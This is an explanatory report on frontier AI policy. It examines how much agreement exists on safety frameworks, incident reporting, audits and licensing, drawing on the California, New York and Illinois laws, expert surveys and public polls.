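# Which policy proposals for frontier AI enjoy broad agreement, and why audits are among them

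## Frontier AI, policy instruments and three kinds of agreement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Legislators worry that such models could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape their makers' control. Many people have proposed rules for the companies that train them. Some of those rules are now law in California, New York and Illinois, while others are still proposals. Advocates often say that nearly everyone supports a handful of them, but whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as support.

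*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of five policy proposals, defines the frontier loosely, as capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". A company about to start a training run needs a firmer definition, so legislators use the amount of computation that goes into training. Under the first of the state laws, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and the heavier duties apply to this group.

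The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word. The definitions exclude firms that only use or build on somebody else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A bank that runs a chatbot on a rented model, for example, is not a frontier developer. Because computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and the threshold will become outdated, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

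All three laws focus on "catastrophic risk", which covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most everyday complaints about AI, such as biased decisions or small-scale fraud, fall well short of these thresholds.

### Five instruments

A policy instrument is a specific tool for steering conduct. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Incident reporting* is a duty to tell an authority about specified harmful or dangerous events by a deadline. *Whistleblower protection* bars a company from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers. California's law contains all three, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

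An *audit* is an independent party's check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. It tests whether the risk management processes documented in a company's framework operate as intended (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

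*Licensing* forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A government can get early access to AI models without licensing them. President Trump's order of June 2026 could give security agencies an early look at the models most capable of cyberattacks, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But developers take part voluntarily, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch.

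### Whose agreement matters

Developers come first, because they hold the information and bear the costs. Academic researchers do much of the policy design. California's legislature credited an expert working group with the principles behind SB 53, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sums up its approach as "trust but verify". Some civil society groups worry mainly about catastrophe, and others mainly about consumers, competition and civil rights.

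In the US, support from legislators of both parties matters because a law that one party writes alone is easier for the other to undo. Legislators sometimes work across party lines, as when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill in June 2026. It included three years of preemption, during which federal law would displace state laws on the same matter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The US administration is a separate actor and prefers voluntary arrangements. It finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, which made it hard for outsiders to agree or disagree with its contents.

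European Union rules also influence how American bills are drafted. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, would treat a developer as compliant with the bill's publication duties if the developer agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements. The last group is the public, whose views reach legislators mostly through surveys.

Narayanan and colleagues warn that companies disagree a fair amount with one another, as do researchers and policymakers, so a statement from one company is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

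### Principle, text and practice

*Agreement in principle* is endorsement of an instrument in general terms, with no cost or detail attached. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that included independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as a continuation of self-regulation. Agreement among six competitors has some value, but the obligation is moral and no court could enforce it.

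*Agreement on text* is support for a particular rule as worded, shown by votes, signatures and enactment. It is much harder to get. New York's legislature passed one version of the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025, and the governor signed a weaker one in December. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

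*Agreement in practice* is conduct that follows the rule, including when following it is costly. The early record is patchy. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. There is hardly any record of audits under the new Illinois law, because the duty begins only on January 1, 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Agreement in practice can also be stronger than agreement in opinion, since a company may lobby against a bill and then comply with it scrupulously.

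A hypothetical poll illustrates how much the three kinds of agreement can differ. Suppose every group surveyed favours "safety checks" on frontier models, so agreement in principle is 100%, but the groups have different checks in mind. The developers mean evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) that their own staff run before a release. The academics want outside researchers to have access to the model and freedom to publish. A consumer group is thinking of fraud and discrimination in products already on sale. One legislator imagines a federal laboratory testing for weapons knowledge, another from the opposing party imagines an annual inspection with fines, and administration officials would like something voluntary. European regulators mean compliance with their own rules. Most of the public imagine something like a roadworthiness test for cars.

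Suppose a bill would require an annual outside audit of catastrophic risk, with a public report. The developers object to publication, the consumer group to the choice of harms, and the administration to making the audit mandatory. Agreement on this text could be close to nil, even though everyone answered the pollster honestly. If the bill passes anyway but doesn't specify what access the auditor gets, a developer could arguably comply by giving its auditor two days and a folder of summaries. The bill's supporters would then not get the real inspection they voted for.

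Actual proposals show a similar pattern. Narayanan and colleagues point to an academic paper and to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Both are motivated by fear of catastrophic harm, but only the paper recommends licensing.

### Share and spread

Each kind of agreement has a *share*, the percentage of people who agree, and a *spread*, how far the agreement extends across groups that normally oppose each other. A proposal with 70% support, nearly all of it from one party's voters, has a large share but a narrow spread, and it may be dropped after the next election. A proposal with 55% support drawn evenly from both parties may last longer.

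The California and Illinois laws share much of their text, but their sponsorship differs. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) classes the California law as a partisan bill with two Democratic sponsors, and the state senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8. The Illinois law requires more of developers, yet LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) marks its sponsorship "Broadly Bipartisan". Its Democratic sponsor also calls the law bipartisan in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The contrast is suggestive, but sponsorship is limited evidence of agreement because it records only who put their names to a bill. The 29 to 8 total alone also doesn't show how many votes crossed party lines.

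### How 90% can become 37%

The gap between principle and text has a simple arithmetical side. The figures in this example are illustrative and come from no survey. Suppose 90% of people favour audits of frontier developers in principle. A bill then has to settle at least four matters, and the Illinois bill, in the version that preceded final passage, shows what they look like:

- Who may audit? A third party with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer, or the developer in it.
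- Who pays? The developer may, so long as the payment does not depend on the results.
- What may the auditor see? All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules that the developer can impose.
- What becomes public? A summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days.

Suppose 80% of the people who favour audits accept each choice, that their views on one choice are independent of their views on the others, and that rejecting any one choice means rejecting the bill. Then support for the bill is

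0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.9 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. Each choice taken alone would have the backing of 72% of the whole population (0.9 × 0.8), so a drafter could win four separate polls comfortably and still lose the vote on the package.

Independence is the weakest assumption. If the same 20% of supporters object to all four choices, support for the bill is 72%. If each choice offends a different 20%, only a fifth of the supporters remain and support falls to 18%. An intermediate case is that half of the supporters would accept any reasonable design, while the other half accept each choice independently with a probability of 60%. Average acceptance is still 80% per choice, but support for the bill is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^4), or about 51%.

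Real views on regulation are probably correlated, since someone who distrusts the companies will tend to want strict answers to all four questions. That raises support for a bill that is strict or lenient throughout, but may well lower it for a compromise. If two of the choices are strict and two lenient, the people who like the first pair are likely to dislike the second, and support can drop below 37%.

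The other assumption, that supporters will abandon a bill over one clause they dislike, is too pessimistic for most legislatures. If every supporter will accept one such clause, and views on the clauses are independent, support for the bill doubles to about 74%. Negotiators spend much of their effort finding out which clauses people can accept.

### The "Elite Eight"

One attempt to name the widely supported proposals is Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight* (2025), which an advocacy group published that March and named after a round of the US college basketball tournament. The eight proposals are:

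1. national security audits of the most capable models;
2. a duty to publish risk management frameworks;
3. better security at frontier companies;
4. public investment in research on explaining how models work;
5. stronger enforcement of export controls;
6. preparedness exercises;
7. a duty to report cyber breaches;
8. preserving the expertise of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body.

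For most of them, the group quoted supportive statements by companies, trade associations or think tanks, mostly from comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Statements like these put an organisation on record, which makes outright opposition awkward later, and they help legislators decide whom to contact first. They don't measure what share of organisations agree, since nobody counted those that said nothing or said the opposite. The Center for AI Policy itself presents the quotations as examples, not as an exhaustive analysis. It was also campaigning for all eight measures, so it had good reason to look for supporters.

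The larger difficulty is that some of the quoted statements don't closely match the proposals they are meant to support. The audit proposal would *require* independent experts to evaluate every new model above a capability threshold, and developers to demonstrate that it is secure before they deploy it. That is a demanding rule, arguably closer to licensing than to an audit. The quoted organizations asked for less. Anthropic wanted the federal government to build up its capacity for testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wanted national security testing to continue, and Google wanted the government to work with industry on standard protocols. An organization could want any of these things and still oppose a compulsory audit. Support for the breach-reporting proposal is weak in the same way, because it rests on OpenAI calling AI "critical infrastructure" and on Google praising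 the sharing of information about threats. The statements match the NIST proposal much more closely, since business groups, think tanks and Google all praised NIST's work or asked it to do more. The government would pay for that proposal, which may help explain the support.

Narayanan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing whole proposals instead of quotations. All five documents they examined include information sharing and safety frameworks or standards, and three include incident reporting. The academic and congressional proposals include licensing, but SB 1047 does not. Five hand-picked documents cannot yield a percentage either, and the researchers say their cases do not represent whole sectors.

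## What surveys of experts and the public show

Surveys can measure what share of a group supports a policy, if they reach the right people and ask about something close to the rule legislators are considering. The best-known result on audits, that 98% of experts favour them, dates from spring 2023, more than two years before California passed SB 53.

### The 2023 expert survey

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "AGI labs" covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly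 agree). They had to rate 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20, which received only 36 to 39 answers each.

The audit statement was that labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". All 51 respondents rated it: 43 strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed. The 98% who agreed were therefore 50 people. Six other practices had the same share, including evaluations for dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws.

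Suppose the 51 were a random sample from a large population of similar experts, of whom a fraction p agree. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the p at which 50 or more agreements out of 51 would occur only 2.5% of the time:

p^51 + 51 × p^50 × (1 − p) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.896.

The interval, from 90% to 99.95%, is still impressive, but the sample wasn't random and the calculation ignores the 41 experts who didn't reply. If all of them opposed audits, support among the people invited would be 50 out of 92, or 54%. If they split evenly, it would be about 77%. Neither case is likely, but since 54% is the minimum, a majority of the invited experts favoured audits whatever the others thought.

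Agreement varied more on other proposals. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each one, and the mean ratings from AI company staff (up to 25 people) and from other respondents (up to 22).

| Labs should... | Agreed | Mean, company staff | Mean, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| commission third-party model audits | 50 of 51 (98%) | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| report safety incidents | 49 of 51 (96%) | 1.71 | 1.68 |
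| pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 47 of 51 (92%) | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| publish results of external scrutiny | 34 of 38 (89%) | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| commission third-party governance audits | 32 of 37 (86%) | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| register large training runs with a state body | 40 of 51 (78%) | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| notify a state body before deployment | 37 of 51 (73%) | 0.55 | 1.23 |
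| let researchers from other labs examine models | 23 of 39 (59%) | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| notify other labs before deployment | 16 of 38 (42%) | 0.72 | 0.36 |

None of the 50 statements mentions a licence. The closest are the two about registering training runs and notifying a state body, and neither would let a government refuse permission. Even so, they drew less support than audits did, and company staff supported them less than other respondents did. Schuett and colleagues speculate that respondents weren't sure which state body would be appropriate for registration.

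Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support. Of 38 respondents, 16 supported it, only 5 opposed it, and 17 were neutral or didn't know. The most opposed statement, at 16%, was that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, which would heavily burden a leading company. Whistleblower protection wasn't on the list, although one respondent proposed adding it.

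Company staff were more favourable overall, with a mean rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues call these differences significant, but the size of their test statistic implies that they pooled the ratings and treated each person's dozens of answers as independent observations, which makes chance differences look meaningful. They found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement.

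The survey also had separate statements on model audits, which examine the model, and governance audits, which examine how the company makes decisions. The confidence interval for agreement with governance audits runs from about 71% to 95%. The Illinois law's audits of risk processes are arguably closer to governance audits, so the 98% figure for model audits is probably not the best one to quote in support of that law.

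### Objections to the 98%

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the survey in May 2025. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report that both reviewers rated the survey highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second review. The reviewers' criticisms concern how much readers should infer from the numbers.

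The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that safety-minded people may be over-represented among the respondents. Schuett and colleagues largely accept this. They picked the experts by judgement, think they probably favoured people they already knew, and suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and specialists from aviation or nuclear power. They respond that the field was small, so their 92 invitations reached a large part of it. The concern still has some support, since 11 of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at the authors' own institute.

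The choice of statements is also open to criticism. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* quotes the second reviewer's point that some statements came from practices the labs already had or planned, so lab staff were likely to agree with them. This applies to audits, which Schuett and colleagues give as an example of a planned practice. They acknowledge that the length of the survey limited the list, and respondents suggested 50 further practices, but this doesn't fully address the criticism of how the statements were chosen. However, people outside the companies, who had no plans of their own to defend, rated audits just as highly.

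Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. They call the result "a feature, not a bug", because broad support shows which practices are worth working out in detail. That is reasonable as a research plan, but it is less helpful to legislators, because the audit statement settles none of the design choices they have to make when writing a bill. The statement is also about what labs should do, not what the law should require of them, so someone who opposes all AI regulation could have ticked "strongly agree".

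The most damaging objection is probably that the survey didn't present any practice as having drawbacks. The first reviewer asked whether people would still support audits "if they significantly delayed product releases", and the results can't show that. Schuett and colleagues admit that they didn't ask respondents for their reasons, and they want later studies to explore those reasons and the obstacles to implementing each practice.

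### Later surveys of experts

Respondents to a later survey on systemic risks from general-purpose AI judged whether each measure would be effective, which is a harder test. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective. Incident reporting and the sharing of security information did slightly better, at 70% to 91%. Audits stayed near the top of the list, but agreement was well below the 98% in the earlier survey.

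*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) dealt more closely with the details that lawmakers have to settle. Schuett ran the survey with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in September and October 2024. A threshold here is a level of risk, capability or computing power beyond which a developer has to take further precautions. Of 379 invited experts, 166 took part and rated up to 98 statements. The group was broader than in 2023, with only about a fifth from the private sector.

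The most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with a mean of 1.56 on the same scale from −2 to 2. The least popular, at −1.43, was that companies alone should set them. A statement that would let unaccredited auditors verify thresholds alongside accredited ones was among the five that divided respondents most. Most agreed that a company should disclose when it crosses a threshold, but there was no consensus on what else it should then do.

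Private-sector respondents were again less supportive of informing public authorities. Their mean score for notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold was 0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else. The 2023 survey had a similar gap on notifying governments, and this time the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have nudged respondents towards them.

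Some larger expert surveys cover risks more than policy instruments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, surveyed in three rounds in late 2025 (*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, 2026). They put most of the responsibility on frontier developers and on governments and other governance bodies, and gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Someone could accept these findings and still prefer liability or compulsory insurance to audits. A survey of foreign policy specialists provides little more evidence about instruments. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal found that respondents disagreed on almost everything except that no one is prepared to govern the AI that may be coming.

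Officials who might have to apply such rules were less enthusiastic about one kind of audit. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, 72% backed regulation to ensure that deployed AI is safe, robust and fair, but only 52% backed bias audits for AI used in employment decisions. This fits the idea that support shrinks as a proposal becomes more specific, though the comparison is only suggestive because bias in hiring is a different subject from catastrophic risk.

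### Polls of the public

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the public poll question closest to the experts' question on audits. In June 2026, the polling firm asked 1,690 US adults about requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 89% were in favour and 11% against. Publishing safety-test results was equally popular, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

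Those answer choices did not include an unsure option. On other questions in the same poll that did, 35% were unsure who should have the final say in disputes between government and companies, and 56% were unsure whom to trust to judge whether a model is safe. A fair part of the 89% may therefore be people without a firm view who had to pick a side.

A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute had polled 1,007 likely voters with more careful wording. *AI Toplines* (2026) reproduces the questions, which often include an argument from each side and offer "not sure" as an answer. On a "formal safety review" for advanced models before release, 65% were in favour, 19% against and 15% unsure. That support is 24 points below Verasight's figure. Excluding unsure voters raises it to 65/(65 + 19), or 77%, so the lack of a "not sure" option in Verasight's poll could alone account for about half the gap.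 The rest may come from the opposing argument, which was about red tape and too much government control, or from the difference between asking about government review and asking about independent reviewers. Likely voters may also differ from adults in general.

Most people seem to support regulating AI even after hearing the case against it. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 2025) describes a poll of 1,202 adults who first read a briefing and arguments from both sides, all reviewed by experts from each side. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing. Even so, 79% then favoured a compulsory government test before an AI program goes into use, and 78% favoured letting the government audit programs already in use and order fixes.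 Both figures were within two points of the 2024 results. The questions concerned AI that makes decisions about people, for example in hiring or banking, so the answers are only indirect evidence of opinion on frontier models. They also concerned audits by the government, not by an independent firm.

### How the alternative on offer changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's poll asked twice about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, until further research proves them safe. Both questions described the ban almost identically. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures and security standards. Many of the 63% evidently wanted some regulation, and the ban was the only kind that question offered.

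This matters for licensing in particular. In another of the institute's polls, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% preferred an approach under which companies could release new models only after a government board had certified their precautions, which is very close to a licence. But that option also included mandatory security standards, and the alternatives ranged from pausing the technology to leaving companies free. The poll therefore can't separate support for certification from support for a moderate approach.

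The AI Policy Institute has an interest in what its polls find, and it promotes them under titles such as *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. Its report on the June poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), claims in one heading that every oversight measure tested clears 65% among Republicans, but the institute's own toplines put Republicans at 62% for required review and 61% for government-led standards. To its credit, the institute publishes the question wording, and the report states that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. The 78% comes from a question that offered a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation at all.

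### Differences between the parties

On specific instruments, Democrats and Republicans give similar answers. The figures below are percentages in favour.

| Proposal | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before decision-making AI goes into use | Program for Public Consultation | 79 | 81 | 84 |
| Government audit of decision-making AI already in use | Program for Public Consultation | 78 | 78 | 82 |
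| Compulsory safety tests by companies before release | AI Policy Institute | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI Policy Institute | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| Required government review, chosen over voluntary review | AI Policy Institute | 65 | 70 | 62 |
| National security testing by government experts | AI Policy Institute | 59 | 56 | 65 |

The AI Policy Institute's poll sampled roughly 350 people from each party, and its stated margin of error implies that chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps between the parties of about ten points or more. The poll therefore can't show that Republicans favor national security testing more than Democrats do, but it can rule out a partisan gap as wide as those on many other issues. Age may matter more than party, since only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review.

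Other pollsters have also found strong Republican support. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covered a May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% none. Excluding unsure voters raises the AI Policy Institute's figure from 62% to 72%, close to the 71% in the May poll. Both organisations, however, want more regulation.

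Democrats and Republicans differ more when the question is general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from a panel recruited by probability sampling, which is usually more reliable than an online panel that people choose to join. In June and July 2026, 68% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans. One likely reason for the 22-point gap is that respondents were judging a government that Republicans run, which they don't do when asked about testing or whistleblowers.

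International cooperation is also divisive. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 and found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act independently. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards and found a much smaller gap, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favor.

### Public preferences in seven countries

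Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to examine trade-offs more directly. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in aim (safety or innovation), overseer (government or technology firms) and level (national or international). From many such choices, they could estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal.

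Safety had the largest effect on people's choices, with proposals that prioritised it chosen about 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation, or roughly 56% to 44%. The preference for government over company oversight was only about a quarter as large. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute favoured government-led over company-led standards by a much wider margin, 62% to 24%. The two results measure different things, since a direct question isolates one choice while a conjoint experiment makes people weigh several at once. But a bill also bundles several choices, so the smaller figure may be a better guide to how much the choice of overseer would sway people.

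People in the US, the UK, Germany and China clearly preferred government oversight. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When people rated proposals one at a time, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that few people would reject regulation because they disliked its overseer. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't offer an independent auditor as an option, so their experiment can't show whether people would prefer one to a government inspector.

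## The duties that most frontier AI laws share, and where the laws differ

An enacted law is better evidence of agreement on specific wording than any poll, because legislators have to vote on that wording while companies and campaigners press them to change it. This evidence can still be misleading, because sponsors tend to drop disputed clauses until the bill has enough votes to pass.

California's state assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 in September 2025, according to a California Legislature analysis. Another analysis by the legislature lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models private.

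### Four duties in nine frameworks

In 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine approaches to governing frontier AI. The nine in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* are a mixture of laws, bills and promises:

- the laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315);
- bills still before the legislatures of Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630);
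- SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024;
- the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI;
- the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed in 2024;
- a transparency framework that Anthropic wrote as a model for legislators.

All nine require developers to keep a safety framework, publish it (if only in redacted form), assess the risks of their models, and act to reduce those risks. Eight also include security measures to keep intruders and unauthorised staff away from a model and its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. CSIS finds it surprising that Anthropic's proposal, the ninth, leaves these measures out. Most of the nine also protect whistleblowers and require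 incident reports, but the details of these rules vary more.

The agreement among all nine frameworks reflects far fewer than nine independent judgements. Many of the same people shaped several of them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report on frontier AI and became vice-chair of another of the code's working groups. Largely the same companies commented on every text. Legislators also copied one another. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened the final negotiations over New York's bill with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators then won back a few stronger provisions.

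The four duties are also fairly easy for the leading companies to meet, because these companies already had safety frameworks when California made such frameworks compulsory. CSIS finds that states have enacted modest bills that mirror industry practice, while the most demanding ones have failed. But a legal duty also binds a company that might otherwise abandon its framework when a competitor pulls ahead, and it applies to new companies that never made a voluntary commitment.

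### How the three state laws work

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as a single template. A large frontier developer preparing to release a model has much the same duties under all three.

A developer must first publish a framework. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that the framework must cover. The central ones are the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply beyond them, and the review of both before deciding to release a model. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the ability to give a chemistry student useful help in making a nerve agent, and promise to offer any model beyond it only to vetted customers. Other topics include the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased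 weights, and risks from models that only the company's own staff use. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. Every developer, whatever its revenue, must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies can put this information in the "system card" or "model card" that developers often publish with a new model, so the requirement adds little paperwork for some of them.

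Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are confidential and, by default, due every three months.

A developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. The developer makes the first judgement about what is "necessary", and readers have no obvious way to check whether it is hiding something embarrassing.

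In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A company can be sued for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or violating its own framework. In Illinois, it can also be sued for failing to have an audit. The laws differ mainly in administration.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
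|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| What the framework describes | how the developer "approaches" ten topics | "in detail" how it "handles" them | how it "approaches" them |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | none | every two years | every year |
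| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | yes |

New York's column describes the law as amended. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, three months after she signed the original bill.

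The penalties are small for a large frontier developer, which by definition has annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, and a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6%. A company that breaks several promises could face several penalties, and if it were publicly sued over safety, it might lose more money from departing customers than from fines. Still, a company that stood to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release could easily afford the penalty.

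### The European version

The EU's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, divides general-purpose models into two tiers by the computation used to train them. CSIS puts the lower threshold at 10^23 operations, above which a developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 operations must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and secure it against attack.

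The Act states these duties broadly, and the details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, although the Act's duties are mandatory either way. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers much the same topics as an American framework but also requires outside evaluations of models. A company can skip these evaluations if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company can't find suitable experts.

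The laws differ more in what officials can enforce. The EU AI Act requires companies to mitigate serious risks, so European officials can in principle argue that a company's safeguards are too weak. California's attorney general mostly has to show that a company broke its own framework, withheld a document or misled people. A company that has poor safeguards but describes them honestly may not have broken any rule in California.

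### Disclosure first

The case for the American approach starts from how little anyone knows about which precautions work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by relying on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to check their claims. If a legislature wrote specific safety tests into a statute, it would have to amend the statute each time the tests went out of date.

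Critics object that developers write the standards they are held to. A committee analysis for the California Assembly acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The California Governor's Office (2025) describes the framework as an account of how a company "has incorporated" national and international standards, but the statute only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" incorporating them. A company that incorporates very few could meet that requirement truthfully.

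Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks can punish the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises twelve weeks of testing before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". Under commercial pressure, the first tests its new model for ten weeks and the second for two days. The first has broken its framework and faces a penalty, while the second has arguably complied. Both then have a reason to promise less in future.

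New York's law partly addresses the objection. It requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" in a framework, and the new state office can make rules that could specify how much detail is enough. But Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the text that replaced it leaves most of the specifics to the developers.

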